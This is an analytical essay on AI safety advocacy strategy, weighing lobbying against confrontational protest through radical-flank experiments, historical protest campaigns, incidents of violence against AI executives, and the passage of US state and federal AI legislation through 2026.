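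Reporters have followed these connections for years. VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety*, from March 2024, discussed a supposed "web" of effective altruists working on AI security in Washington. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer described an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley that required online creators to devote 60% of their content during the program to AI's effects on society. Such reports make it easier to accuse lobbyists of astroturfing if they share the fellowship's donors.

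American law lets protesters and lobbyists cooperate quite freely, but is much stricter about elections. A 501(c)(3) charity can't give a super PAC free staff time or its mailing list, because that would count as taking part in a campaign. It may share an office with a sister 501(c)(4) if the two keep separate accounts and each pays its own costs. A lobbyist who also advises a super PAC must be especially careful. If a congresswoman tells him which advertisements she needs and he passes this on, the PAC's spending may become an illegal contribution to her. If he offers her the PAC's help in exchange for a vote, he may be committing bribery.

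British law also discourages coordination. Before a general election, groups that spend money on a common plan must usually each count the combined total against their own spending limit. Two groups that campaign jointly may therefore be able to spend less in total than if they campaigned separately.

Individuals can tie groups together even when the groups keep separate accounts. Mark Beall co-founded Gladstone AI, a consultancy that wrote a report on AI's dangers for the US State Department, and by the time the report came out he had left to run an AI safety super PAC. Jeffrey Ladish runs Palisade Research, which publishes experiments on how AI systems misbehave. He has also appeared in a viral video with Bernie Sanders and in the trailer for the documentary *The AI Doc*, and that trailer has 5.8 million views on YouTube. These appearances give his research a much bigger audience, but a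 Republican aide who has seen the Sanders video may trust Palisade's next experiment less.

A shared name can do similar damage. PauseAI and PauseAI US have different leaders, but when PauseAI, the international body, asked for donations on LessWrong, it had to answer questions about tweets by Elmore, who leads PauseAI US. One reader argued that whatever either group does will reflect on both, and that only changing a name would stop this. One insider complained that Elmore had repeatedly attacked him and other advocates on Twitter, including people who lobby Congress for AI safety. He said her posts made it very hard for people like him to work with PauseAI US, and that he would give the international body nothing while it kept the name. A PauseAI US employee replied that the group's top priority was getting volunteers into meetings with congressional offices, and defended confronting people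 who join AI companies. Another reader thought Elmore probably did more good than harm.

Groups can also undermine each other by making contradictory demands of the same office. PETA, the most confrontational of the large animal charities, has publicly condemned three others for sitting on the board of the Global Animal Partnership, which certifies meat sold at Whole Foods. It says the partnership's labels mislead shoppers. Suppose one AI group tells a Senate aide that mandatory testing is an essential first step, and another tells him it will only help the companies carry on. An aide who would rather do nothing can quote either group against the other.

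Demands of different sizes don't have to conflict. *A new framing to replace welfarism vs abolitionism* argues that all animal advocates, even radical ones, work by increments and differ only about which ones to pursue. An advocate who wants a ban on superintelligence can likewise support mandatory testing. It would also help if a politician's aide knew whom to ask about the movement's demands, but nobody in AI safety has the authority to answer. A participant in the LessWrong discussion recalled that politicians in the civil rights era knew which leaders to call.

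Coordination can keep groups from contradicting each other, but they may have to leave out what matters most to them. The organisers of London's February march agreed beforehand to demand a pause. One marcher, who liked the alliance, was troubled that PauseAI's speaker never mentioned extinction. He also disputed PauseAI's later claim that people who came because of present harms had arrived at the demand for a pause "of their own accord". He had sat through the closing assembly and seen nobody change their mind.

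### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. A bill to require tests of frontier models has a 20% chance of passing if its supporters only lobby. Adding protest raises the chance to 26% if legislators see the lobbyists as separate from the protesters, and lowers it to 14% if they don't.

If *p* is the probability that legislators see the two groups as separate, the bill's percentage chance of passing with the protest is 26*p* + 14(1 − *p*), or 14 + 12*p*. This equals the 20 percent chance without the protest when *p* is 0.5, so the protest is worth holding only if legislators are more likely than not to see the groups as separate.

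The break-even point is the harm divided by the sum of the harm and the gain, so it rises above one half when the harm is larger than the gain.

| Gain if seen as separate | Harm if not | Break-even chance of being seen as separate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 3 points | 33% |
| 6 points | 6 points | 50% |
| 6 points | 12 points | 67% |
| 6 points | 18 points | 75% |

With the original numbers, protest lowers the bill's chance of passing to 18.8% if *p* is 40% and raises it to 21.2% if *p* is 60%. Finding a different donor for the marchers could therefore help the bill more than doubling the size of the march. An organisation that both lobbies and protests can't present its protesters as a separate group, so it has to hope that its protests are respectable enough to do little harm, as PauseAI's rules are meant to ensure. The experiments on radical flanks give some idea of the size of the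 real gains and harms.

This calculation leaves out the cost of protest. If spending the same money on another lobbyist would raise the bill's chance of passing to 22%, the chance with protest has to exceed 22% rather than 20%, and the break-even point rises from 50% to 67%.

### The case for specialising

Most AI safety groups are small. A group with $300,000 a year can pay for two or three experienced people. If they all lobby, they can get to know a committee's staff well enough to be useful when a bill comes up. If one of them organises marches and another recruits volunteers for elections, the group may do all three jobs badly. Lobbyists gain access through repeated meetings, so halving a lobbying programme may well reduce its results by much more than half.

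The skills also transfer poorly. One volunteer with PauseAI Australia spent about six hours writing his first email to a politician and called his first meeting with a staffer "woeful". The staffer told him that frontier AI wasn't her MP's department and that no constituent had ever raised the subject. New volunteers can now take an experienced colleague along, which should help, but learning how a committee works takes years, and so does learning to organise. Schiønning says almost anybody can hold a banner outside a shop, but running a strong pressure campaign takes long practice. He would object that people stuck in one role become less natural in conversation and so do worse. But his own negotiators work on a few subjects with the same companies for years, which is also a kind of specialising.

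A donor can split money between two methods, and an organisation can teach its staff new skills over time, but a person or group has only one reputation. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter from CeSIA noted that a statement on superintelligence from the Future of Life Institute had won far more support than a similar one from PauseAI. He wondered whether some people who agree with a pause prefer not to be associated with PauseAI. PauseAI's leaders replied that ControlAI, another group he had mentioned, had about ten times their budget. That may explain some of the difference, but a senior official deciding whether to sign a statement will still consider which group issued it.

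A lobbying group can specialise and still think protest is useful. It can leave the marches to PauseAI and benefit from any attention they bring. It loses the chance to ask the marchers to wait until after a vote, which could sometimes matter a good deal. But if a senator asks its lobbyist whether she is with the protesters outside, she can truthfully say that she has never worked with them, and no reporter will find a shared bank account that suggests otherwise.

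## Whether confrontational protest helps or harms moderate groups

A lobbyist may gain from the protesters outside a senator's office if she can honestly tell him she has nothing to do with them. She seems reasonable compared with people who have blocked a company's doors, so he may be glad to talk to her. The protest may also be the only reason he is thinking about AI that week. But he may not believe that she has no connection to the protesters, or he or his voters may decide that everybody who worries about AI is a crank.

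Social scientists have tested whether confrontational protest helps or harms moderate groups, mostly with climate and animal-rights protests. No published experiment appears to have tested how people react to AI protests.

### What extreme tactics do to the groups that use them

Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The activist's dilemma*, ran six experiments on how people respond to moderate and extreme protests. They counted a protest as extreme if people saw it as highly disruptive, harmful to others or both. Examples included blocking a highway and vandalising property. The movements included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. In all six experiments, people supported a movement less when its tactics were extreme, and in five they also supported its central cause less. Dolan (2020), in *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce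 popular support*, puts the total number of participants at 3,399.

Extreme tactics also reduced support among people who sympathised with the cause. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that conservatives became less supportive of anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic, and liberals became less supportive of protesters who held up cars on their way to a Trump rally. The researchers think observers judge such tactics immoral, feel less sympathy for the protesters and stop identifying with them. Activists seem to expect the opposite effect. In a pilot study of 121 activists, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, and they thought these would increase public support.

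A larger French experiment also found harm to the cause. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* tested a representative sample of 8,001 people, who learned about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a transport blockade, damage to infrastructure or no protest. The extreme actions reduced support for the group, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax, and the reductions were larger for more extreme actions.

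Other researchers found that people blamed only the activists. In *Worth the Risk?*, Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) reported that people disliked mass obstruction but did not significantly change their views of the activists' goals. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, in which blockades and spray paint turned people against the protesters but not against climate action. A sample of 511 could easily miss a small drop in support for climate action, so the French result deserves more weight.

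James Ozden, who founded Social Change Lab, objects that these experiments show the protest to every participant. In *Feinberg et al., 2020*, he points out that a radical action usually gets far more coverage than a moderate one, so it may do more good overall even if it does less per viewer. This is true only if the average effect on viewers is positive. Suppose a march raises support by 2 points among the 1% of people who hear of it, and a blockade raises it by half a point among 40%. The blockade then adds ten times as much support across the population (0.2 points against 0.02). But if the blockade lowers support by half a point among those who hear of it, as the French results suggest it might, more coverage increases the total loss. Ozden's objection is stronger as an argument about salience, because people who dislike a blockade may still start thinking about the issue.

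### What they do to moderate groups

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments in which each participant read about two groups in one movement. The researchers varied whether the first group's tactics and aims were radical, but everybody read the same description of the second, moderate group. In the animal-rights experiment, the radicals blocked traffic, doused meat trucks with blood and entrails, and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. In the climate experiment, they damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars.

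Among 1,116 people in the first experiment, average support for the moderate group was 5.25 on a seven-point scale when the other group used radical tactics and 5.01 when it did not. Among 1,656 people in the second, the averages were 73.2 and 69.3 out of 100. Each gain was about 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile of support to about the 56th. When the other group used radical tactics, people also saw the moderate group as less extreme by comparison and identified with it more.

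This finding is compatible with the earlier one because the two papers measured support for different groups. The animal-rights experiment shows both effects in the same people. Radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99 and raised support for the moderate group by about a quarter of a point.

The papers disagree about whether confrontational protest reduces support for the cause itself. Feinberg and colleagues usually found that it did, while Simpson and colleagues found no change. Perhaps the presence of a second, moderate group gives people who dislike the radicals another way to stay sympathetic to the cause, but that is a guess.

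Simpson and colleagues also found that the first group's aims made almost no difference to support for the second. People who read about a group that wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year were not significantly more supportive of a moderate climate group than people who read about a group that wanted a 15-year phase-out. This suggests that PauseAI, which demands a pause but marches lawfully, does little to make groups that want licensing look moderate, and that Stop AI's blockades might do more. But reading a mission statement once in an online survey is a poor test of the Overton window, which may take years to move and depends on politicians as well as the public.

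The researchers admit that their design favours a benefit to moderates, since people who read about two groups one after the other will compare them. If more time passed between the two descriptions, people might confuse the groups instead. The researchers also warn that the benefit could shrink or turn into harm if opponents convince the public that the groups are the same.

The French experiment tested for the same benefit and did not find it. If the researchers divided their participants equally among the five conditions, each condition had about 1,600 people, enough to detect a gain of 0.14 standard deviations almost every time. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reported mixed results. In an experiment with 485 people about a British university's catering, a radical flank increased support for the moderates. In another, with 455 people and an American anti-fracking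 campaign, its only effect was to reduce support for the radicals.

### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

The best-known evidence from a real protest concerns Just Stop Oil, a British group that demanded an end to new oil and gas licences. In November 2022, its members spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab commissioned YouGov to poll 1,415 people before and after the protest. Support for the goals of Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%. The Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) converts this rise into about two million more supporters. The fund pays for disruptive protest, so it has an interest in the result.

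The UN climate summit took place during the same fortnight, and there was no comparison group of people who had not heard about the blockade. Social Change Lab therefore checked whether support rose most among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. It did, but the link was weak. Each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 extra points of support for Friends of the Earth, and average awareness rose by 0.21 points. Even if awareness caused the support, it would explain only about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in the average support score, or a third. If the same share applies to the percentages, the blockade accounts for about one of the 3.3 percentage points that Friends of the Earth gained.

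Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with more support for climate policies. People who were already unenthusiastic about Friends of the Earth became slightly less favourable to climate policy, which suggests some polarisation.

| Study | Method | People | Support for the radicals or their cause | Support for moderates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and colleagues | Six experiments | 3,399 | Lower for the movement in all six, for the cause in five | – |
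| Simpson and colleagues | Two experiments | 2,772 | Lower for the radical group, unchanged for the cause | Up about 0.14 standard deviations |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | One experiment, France | 8,001 | Lower for the group, the movement and its policies | No gain found |
| Dasch and colleagues | Two experiments, UK and US | 940 | Lower for the radicals in the US experiment | Higher in the UK experiment |
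| Social Change Lab | Survey before and after a blockade, UK | 1,415 | No significant link with support for climate policies | Up 3.3 percentage points, partly for other reasons |

In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) followed the group for three years. Just Stop Oil got far more press coverage than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth, but only 14% of the articles that mentioned it also mentioned oil and gas licences. In a small survey in July 2023, 83% of 250 people had heard of the group, but only 17 people could describe its demand fairly accurately. Still, the number of articles about licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 that August, just after a surge in coverage of the protests. The researchers think the group made licences a more prominent issue without changing what people thought about them.

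Conservative ministers attacked the Labour Party by linking it to Just Stop Oil, a more radical group that also opposed new oil and gas licences. Grant Shapps, then energy secretary, called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". Labour still won the 2024 election, and Just Stop Oil ended its disruptive protests in March 2025, saying it had achieved its demand. Berglund and colleagues say it is impossible to know whether any party would have taken a different position without the protests.

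Politicians also cited Just Stop Oil when they gave the police and courts more power over protests. Many people had wanted tougher laws before the group existed, so it was not the only cause. But the laws apply to everybody, including lawful groups such as PauseAI UK, and a survey of support for Friends of the Earth would not measure that harm.

### Violent and nonviolent protest in the 1960s

The political scientist Omar Wasow studied how Black-led protests in the 1960s affected American elections. He compared counties near the protests with other counties, and examined news coverage and speeches in Congress. Nonviolent protest, especially when police or vigilantes attacked the marchers, drew attention to civil rights and was associated with a gain of 1.6% to 2.5% in the Democratic share of the presidential vote nearby, according to PoliSciData. When protesters started the violence, news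 coverage and politicians' speeches focused more on social control.

Violence might have been more common in places that were already changing politically, so Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, when riots followed the murder of Martin Luther King, to isolate the effect of the riots. Rain keeps people at home but has no obvious connection with how a county will vote seven months later, so it affects where riots happen more or less at random. He estimated that violent protest moved 1.5% to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans in 1968. Richard Nixon won the popular vote by less than one percentage point, so this may have decided the election.

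Ryan Enos, another political scientist, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that racial tension in the 1960s was near its peak for the century and that that decade's riots were far more destructive than recent ones. His research with colleagues found that the 1992 Los Angeles riot increased support for school spending in local ballots, so violence does not always push voters to the right.

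Wasow did not measure support for moderate civil rights groups. In a 1984 study of their income, the sociologist Herbert Haines found that white donors gave them more as radical Black groups became prominent. The same unrest could have lost the Democrats an election while raising money for moderate groups. But donors may also have had other reasons to give. A larger study of mass nonviolent movements found that armed groups fighting for the same cause made no consistent difference to whether the movements succeeded.

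### The campaign against genetically modified crops

The European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops is a closer precedent for AI, because it won something like a pause on a new technology. The EU approved no new GM crops between late 1998 and 2004. In June 1999 five governments, including France and Italy, said they would block approvals until the rules were stricter. British supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand food. More than 20 years after the pause ended, the only GM crop European farmers grow in any quantity is one type of maize, mostly in Spain.

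Some campaigners against GM crops broke the law by pulling up trial crops in Britain and France. In July 1999 Peter Melchett, the head of Greenpeace UK, led a raid on a field of GM maize in Norfolk. A jury acquitted him and 27 others of criminal damage the following year, which suggests that at least some ordinary people sympathised with them. Other campaigners lobbied for labels and wrote to supermarkets.

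Destroying crops evidently did not ruin the campaign, but it is hard to show that it helped. The Norfolk raid came a month after the five governments' declaration and after several supermarkets had acted, although activists had by then been raiding smaller sites for about two years. Shoppers also had a separate reason to distrust officials about food, since the British government had insisted for years that beef was safe before admitting in 1996 that BSE, or mad cow disease, had probably killed people.

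Supermarkets could drop GM soya without losing customers, because it offered shoppers no benefit they could see. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots and would notice if they disappeared, but they would be much less likely to notice a halt to training new models. A pause on development might therefore be easier to win than a ban on use.

### Threats and violence over AI

Activists in the campaign against GM crops attacked plants, whereas the two most serious incidents connected with AI activism involved an alleged threat to people and an attack on someone's home.

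In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after the authorities and company security warned of a threat. Transformer reported the following week that the threat allegedly came from a senior member of Stop AI, but its article mentioned no arrest or charge. Stop AI and PauseAI both issued statements condemning violence.

The attack on Sam Altman's house happened between 3am and 4am on 10 April 2026. Police arrested the suspect outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. They reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives, and he had written online about extinction risk. As last reported, he was under arrest and had not stood trial. Police also arrested two people for shooting at the house within 48 hours of the first attack, then released them while the investigation continued. The two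 reportedly had no connection with the first suspect.

PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". People in AI safety generally condemned it too, but Transformer found Reddit and Instagram users praising the attacker, and one asked where to contribute to a bail fund. A few comments can't show what the public thought, and the experiments suggest that most people would have disapproved of the attack.

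John Sherman's case involved only words, and there are no reports of legal proceedings. The Center for AI Safety said the connotation of his remark about burning down the labs did not reflect its values. Sherman said he meant that people would reasonably want to shut down AI development once they learned that it was risking their lives. He kept campaigning and became president of the AI Risk Network.

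Nobody seems to have measured how any of this affected support for AI safety groups. An NBC News poll from around the time of the attack found that voters had a worse net opinion of AI than of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, but it did not ask about the activists. PauseAI's sign-ups rose sharply in the summer and autumn. ControlAI gained 13 British signatures between February and early May, though all of them may have come before the attack. PauseAI ran short of money later in the year, but it had never had much, and there is no sign that donors left because of the attack. A large collapse in support would probably be visible by now, but the groups could have lost the support of two or three officials without it becoming public.

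### How groups police their members

PauseAI bans illegal activity, as do several other groups. When Stop AI's founders left PauseAI over the ban, the split set PauseAI's tactics clearly apart from theirs, a difference that Simpson and colleagues think can benefit moderate groups. PauseAI also lost whatever influence it had over people who wanted to go beyond legal protest.

Such rules work poorly for people on the edge of a group. The suspect in the Altman case had posted on PauseAI's public chat server under the name "Butlerian Jihadist", a reference to the crusade against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. Posting there does not make someone a member, but a newspaper can still report the connection. A moderator could delete an open threat, but the username was not one. PauseAI also could not exclude everyone who thinks AI may kill us all, because most of its leaders think so too.

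Groups can control their own staff more easily. By parting with Sherman quickly, the Center for AI Safety could tell officials that it did not tolerate such language. But it also lost someone with decades of experience in television and video, soon after deciding it needed him to reach the public.

Leicht sees a popular movement as a risk to respectable organisations, but Transformer suggests that organising might reduce the danger of violence by giving frightened people something lawful to do. It points out that decades of warnings about climate change have not led to many attacks on oil executives. But the suspect in April had already found PauseAI, which offered him the chance to march and write to politicians. If he did what police allege, having a lawful outlet did not stop him, though we can't tell from one case how many other people such outlets have restrained.

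### From public opinion to a few officials

The studies mostly measure average public opinion, whereas a lobbyist may fear losing the trust of a few officials. A gain of 0.14 standard deviations in public support would help Friends of the Earth, which needs members. It would help CeSIA much less if one of the few people who matter for AI policy in Paris stopped answering its messages.

Officials may be better than the public at telling groups apart, since they meet them, and that would help a lobbyist whose organisation had never worked with the protesters. But Shapps surely knew that the Labour Party was not part of Just Stop Oil. He linked the two because it was useful to him, and a lobbyist can't prevent this by keeping separate accounts or explaining the difference more clearly. An official who already wants to help her has the opposite incentive and will probably accept her explanation.

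The contrast effect also requires people to have heard of both groups. Friends of the Earth has been famous in Britain for decades, but few Americans could name a moderate AI safety organisation. If they read about a blockade at OpenAI, they may take the protesters to be the whole movement. The loss of support that Feinberg and colleagues found would then apply, with no well-known moderate group to benefit.

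In a study published in 2017, Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave showed elected officials in Belgium different versions of a television report about a demonstration. The officials cared more about the issue, and moved closer to the protesters' position, when the crowd was large and its members agreed with one another. This supports Elmore's view that politicians respond to visible demand, but it does not suggest that small blockades help much. The experiment also did not test whether politicians would still meet a moderate group after a radical one had misbehaved.

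The experiments suggest that the gain from radical tactics is small, but they provide almost no evidence about how much those tactics harm moderate groups' standing with officials. A small group could lose none of its access or most of it. The break-even example therefore still lacks its most important number, the size of this harm.

A better study would measure whether mentioning a confrontational protest changes how often legislators agree to meet a moderate group. Researchers could work with a real moderate group that wants to brief American state legislators about AI, and email each legislator to ask for a meeting. Half the emails, chosen at random, would open with a sentence about a recent blockade by a different group, and the rest would not mention it. If about half of the legislators would normally agree to meet, the researchers would need to send each version to roughly 385 legislators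 to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of ten percentage points. There are more than 7,000 state legislators, so the researchers could also test whether it helps to condemn the blockade, and whether it hurts to disclose that both groups have the same donor. The group would have to want the meetings and hold them, so that the study didn't waste legislators' time.

Researchers can't run this experiment on four officials in a president's office. The best available evidence about those officials would be a private log in which several groups record each meeting request, its date and the reply. Groups that kept such logs in the spring of 2026 could compare the weeks before and after the attack on Altman's house. ControlAI counts its meetings and signatures closely, so it may already have much of the data for British legislators.

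## Which strategy moved the laws that passed

Nobody has published logs like that for American AI laws. The best evidence about what moved them comes from dates, votes, amendments and the accounts of participants, who often credit themselves.

### California's two bills

SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety sponsored the bill with Encode and an economic justice group. Some AI company employees and Hollywood actors signed letters in support, but street protest played little visible part.

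OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* says much of the industry fought even this narrow measure "with all their might". Several Californian members of Congress wrote to oppose it. Opponents often argued that the federal government should set the rules. According to Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*, Wiener had heard the same argument from telecoms companies during an earlier fight over net neutrality, and said those companies were the ones stopping Congress from acting.

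Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He said the bill singled out the largest models and would miss smaller ones used in dangerous ways. The bill's supporters blamed lobbying. Both explanations could be true, since a governor who gives way to lobbyists will usually offer a technical reason.

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. In June 2025 they recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and Wiener reshaped a new bill, SB 53, around those ideas. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The law has no shutdown requirement and no ban on releasing dangerous models, and legislators removed an audit requirement before passing it. Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about SB 1047, endorsed SB 53.

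Safety groups sponsored both bills and lobbied for them in much the same way, so how much each bill demanded probably explains more of the difference in outcome than strategy does. Advocates of more demanding bills could plausibly reply that Newsom would never have commissioned the academics if SB 1047 had not reached his desk, which would make the defeated bill partly responsible for the successful one.

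### How New York's law shrank

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat offenders. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reports that a trade group, the Software and Information Industry Association, had urged lawmakers to withdraw the bill.

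New York governors can negotiate changes to a bill with legislative leaders before signing it, and the legislature then passes those changes the following year. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act this way in December 2025. The amendments removed the release ban, cut the maximum fine to $3 million and brought the text much closer to California's law. Developers still have to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards, according to Michigan Public.

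The amendments show what Hochul changed, but not which pressure she was responding to. Leading the Future had announced its campaign against the bill's author, Alex Bores, a month before she signed, and the threat of election spending may have helped weaken the law. But companies had also been lobbying her for months, President Trump had signed an order against state AI laws the week before she signed, and California had just provided a milder text she could copy.

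### The 99 to 1 vote

The two governors might not have signed any AI laws if the Senate had voted differently in July 2025. House Republicans had put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into Trump's budget bill, and Senator Ted Cruz rewrote it so that states with such laws would lose federal grants. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative think tank, had proposed a moratorium the year before. Few people noticed the clause until the House had passed it, according to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the bill and later admitted she had not known the clause was in it.

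On the last weekend of June, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the loudest Republican critic of the moratorium, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version meant to spare state laws that protected children and artists. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* reports that LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis on Sunday night suggesting that the text might not spare those laws, and that advocacy groups took the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that critics said the text also threatened any state rule that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn abandoned the deal that evening. She filed an amendment to delete the moratorium, and the Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 at about four in the morning.

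The margin makes the result look more certain than it was. With all 47 Democrats opposed to the moratorium, its opponents needed four Republicans. Josh Hawley and Rand Paul had already objected, Blackburn became the third and Susan Collins the fourth. After that, senators had little reason to vote for a moratorium that was going to fail. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* reports a claim by Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst, that the near-unanimous vote was arranged to save face. So the outcome depended mainly on what changed Blackburn's mind.

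Populist conservatives claim credit for defeating the AI moratorium. Nguyen reports in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* that Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, phoned Steve Bannon on Monday morning and asked for an hour of his show to attack the deal. Bannon then told Blackburn that his audience would back her if she withdrew. Davis also urged Trump's team to stay silent, and the endorsement that the moratorium's supporters hoped for never came. Republican staffers and lobbyists gave the two men all the credit. So did the Future of Life Institute's head of government affairs, although he could have claimed some for his own side. Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded her.

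Davis said that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times, which is only about 90 contacts per senator if spread evenly. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive group, said its campaigns had led more than 100,000 people to warn Congress about AI policy. MacKenzie, in *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*, counts over 25,000 petitions gathered with the help of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group then led by Brad Carson. PauseAI and Encode had also run phone banks. If the number of callers had been decisive, the moratorium would have failed weeks earlier. But Bannon's listeners vote in Republican primaries, so Republican senators had more reason to fear them. This was a kind of electoral pressure that required no advertising.

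State officials also have a good claim to credit. Seventeen governors and 37 attorneys general wrote to Senate Republicans, and Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, led the Republican governors. Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) describes weeks of pressure from Republican officials and the Heritage Foundation. Their opposition made it respectable for Republicans to defy the White House, but it did not stop Blackburn from making a deal with Cruz after the governors had written.

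Concern for child safety fits her behaviour better. She accepted the compromise when she thought it protected children and artists, and rejected it once she had reason to doubt that. Bereaved parents had campaigned on the same point. One of them, Megan Garcia, who has sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide, wrote to lawmakers that the moratorium would let firms sell dangerous products "with impunity".

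Safety organisations found the flaw in the text and helped build the coalition, and according to Transformer, Blackburn might not have changed her mind without them. ARI says it helped organise 130 groups and 260 state legislators. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that campaigners warned states they could lose access to $42 billion in broadband money, not just the $500 million set aside for AI. None of these arguments was about extinction. Transformer called the result a win for anti-tech groups more than for AI safety, and guessed that a moratorium covering only laws on extreme risks would have passed.

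Most likely, LawAI's analysis gave Blackburn a reason to leave the deal, and Bannon's promise made it safe for her to do so. That makes the vote the best American evidence that inside and outside work can help each other. But Bannon and Davis had their own motives, so safety groups can't count on them next time. Stopping a bill is also easier than passing one, because opponents can object for incompatible reasons while supporters have to agree on a text.

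### Illinois's audits

In May 2026, the Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 to 5 and the House passed it by 110 to 0. The law requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 72 hours and pay for an outside audit every year. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) notes that New York requires only one audit, when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify. Illinois's annual audit revives an idea from SB 1047, which failed to become law.

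Lobbying is easier to trace in Illinois than in the other states. According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, the non-profit Secure AI, which had also sponsored SB 53, supported the audits. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards. Lawmakers then amended the bill to clarify who could be an auditor, what an audit should cover and how to protect company secrets, in response to concerns from Secure AI, Anthropic, Republican senators and the state's emergency agency. They kept the audits but postponed the law's start from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out private lawsuits. National Law Review's *Client Alert- Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says a few provisions, including a ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, still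 begin in 2027.

Press reports of the bill's progress mention no marches or election spending, but they do report that OpenAI and Anthropic supported it throughout. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 less than two years before. A legislator takes little risk by voting for a rule that the best-known companies have accepted. Illinois therefore shows that lobbying can produce a law when the main targets don't resist, but offers little evidence about whether it can overcome their opposition.

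### Federal preemption after the midterms

Supporters of a moratorium tried again in November 2025, when Republicans in Congress circulated new language (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Senator Markey's office noted in a letter that Trump had endorsed adding it to the annual defence bill. That attempt also failed. Trump's order of 11 December then set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" ones from some broadband money.

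The White House has also lobbied states directly. In a February 2026 letter, it told Utah's Senate majority leader that Doug Fiefia's AI transparency bill was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without a dissenting vote, but it died in the Senate. One letter from a powerful insider may have stopped a bill that a super PAC would have needed millions of dollars to fight. Fiefia plans to bring the bill back.

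A draft bill in the US House proposed suspending state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). One safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the suspension. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that in July Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, who wrote the draft, moved its provisions on audits and transparency reports into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. This bill would still have stopped states from adding their own requirements for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

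Democrats won both chambers in November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead. If Congress required an audit every two years, the July text might prevent a state from demanding one every year. With a floor, Illinois could keep its annual audits, and the federal minimum would apply in states with no audit law.

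Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, add that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted her changes. They put the Democrats' majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Democrats would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override a Trump veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects the threat of a veto to favour light regulation. The law firm Jones Walker notes in *AI After The Midterms* that Trump keeps his task force and his other executive powers.

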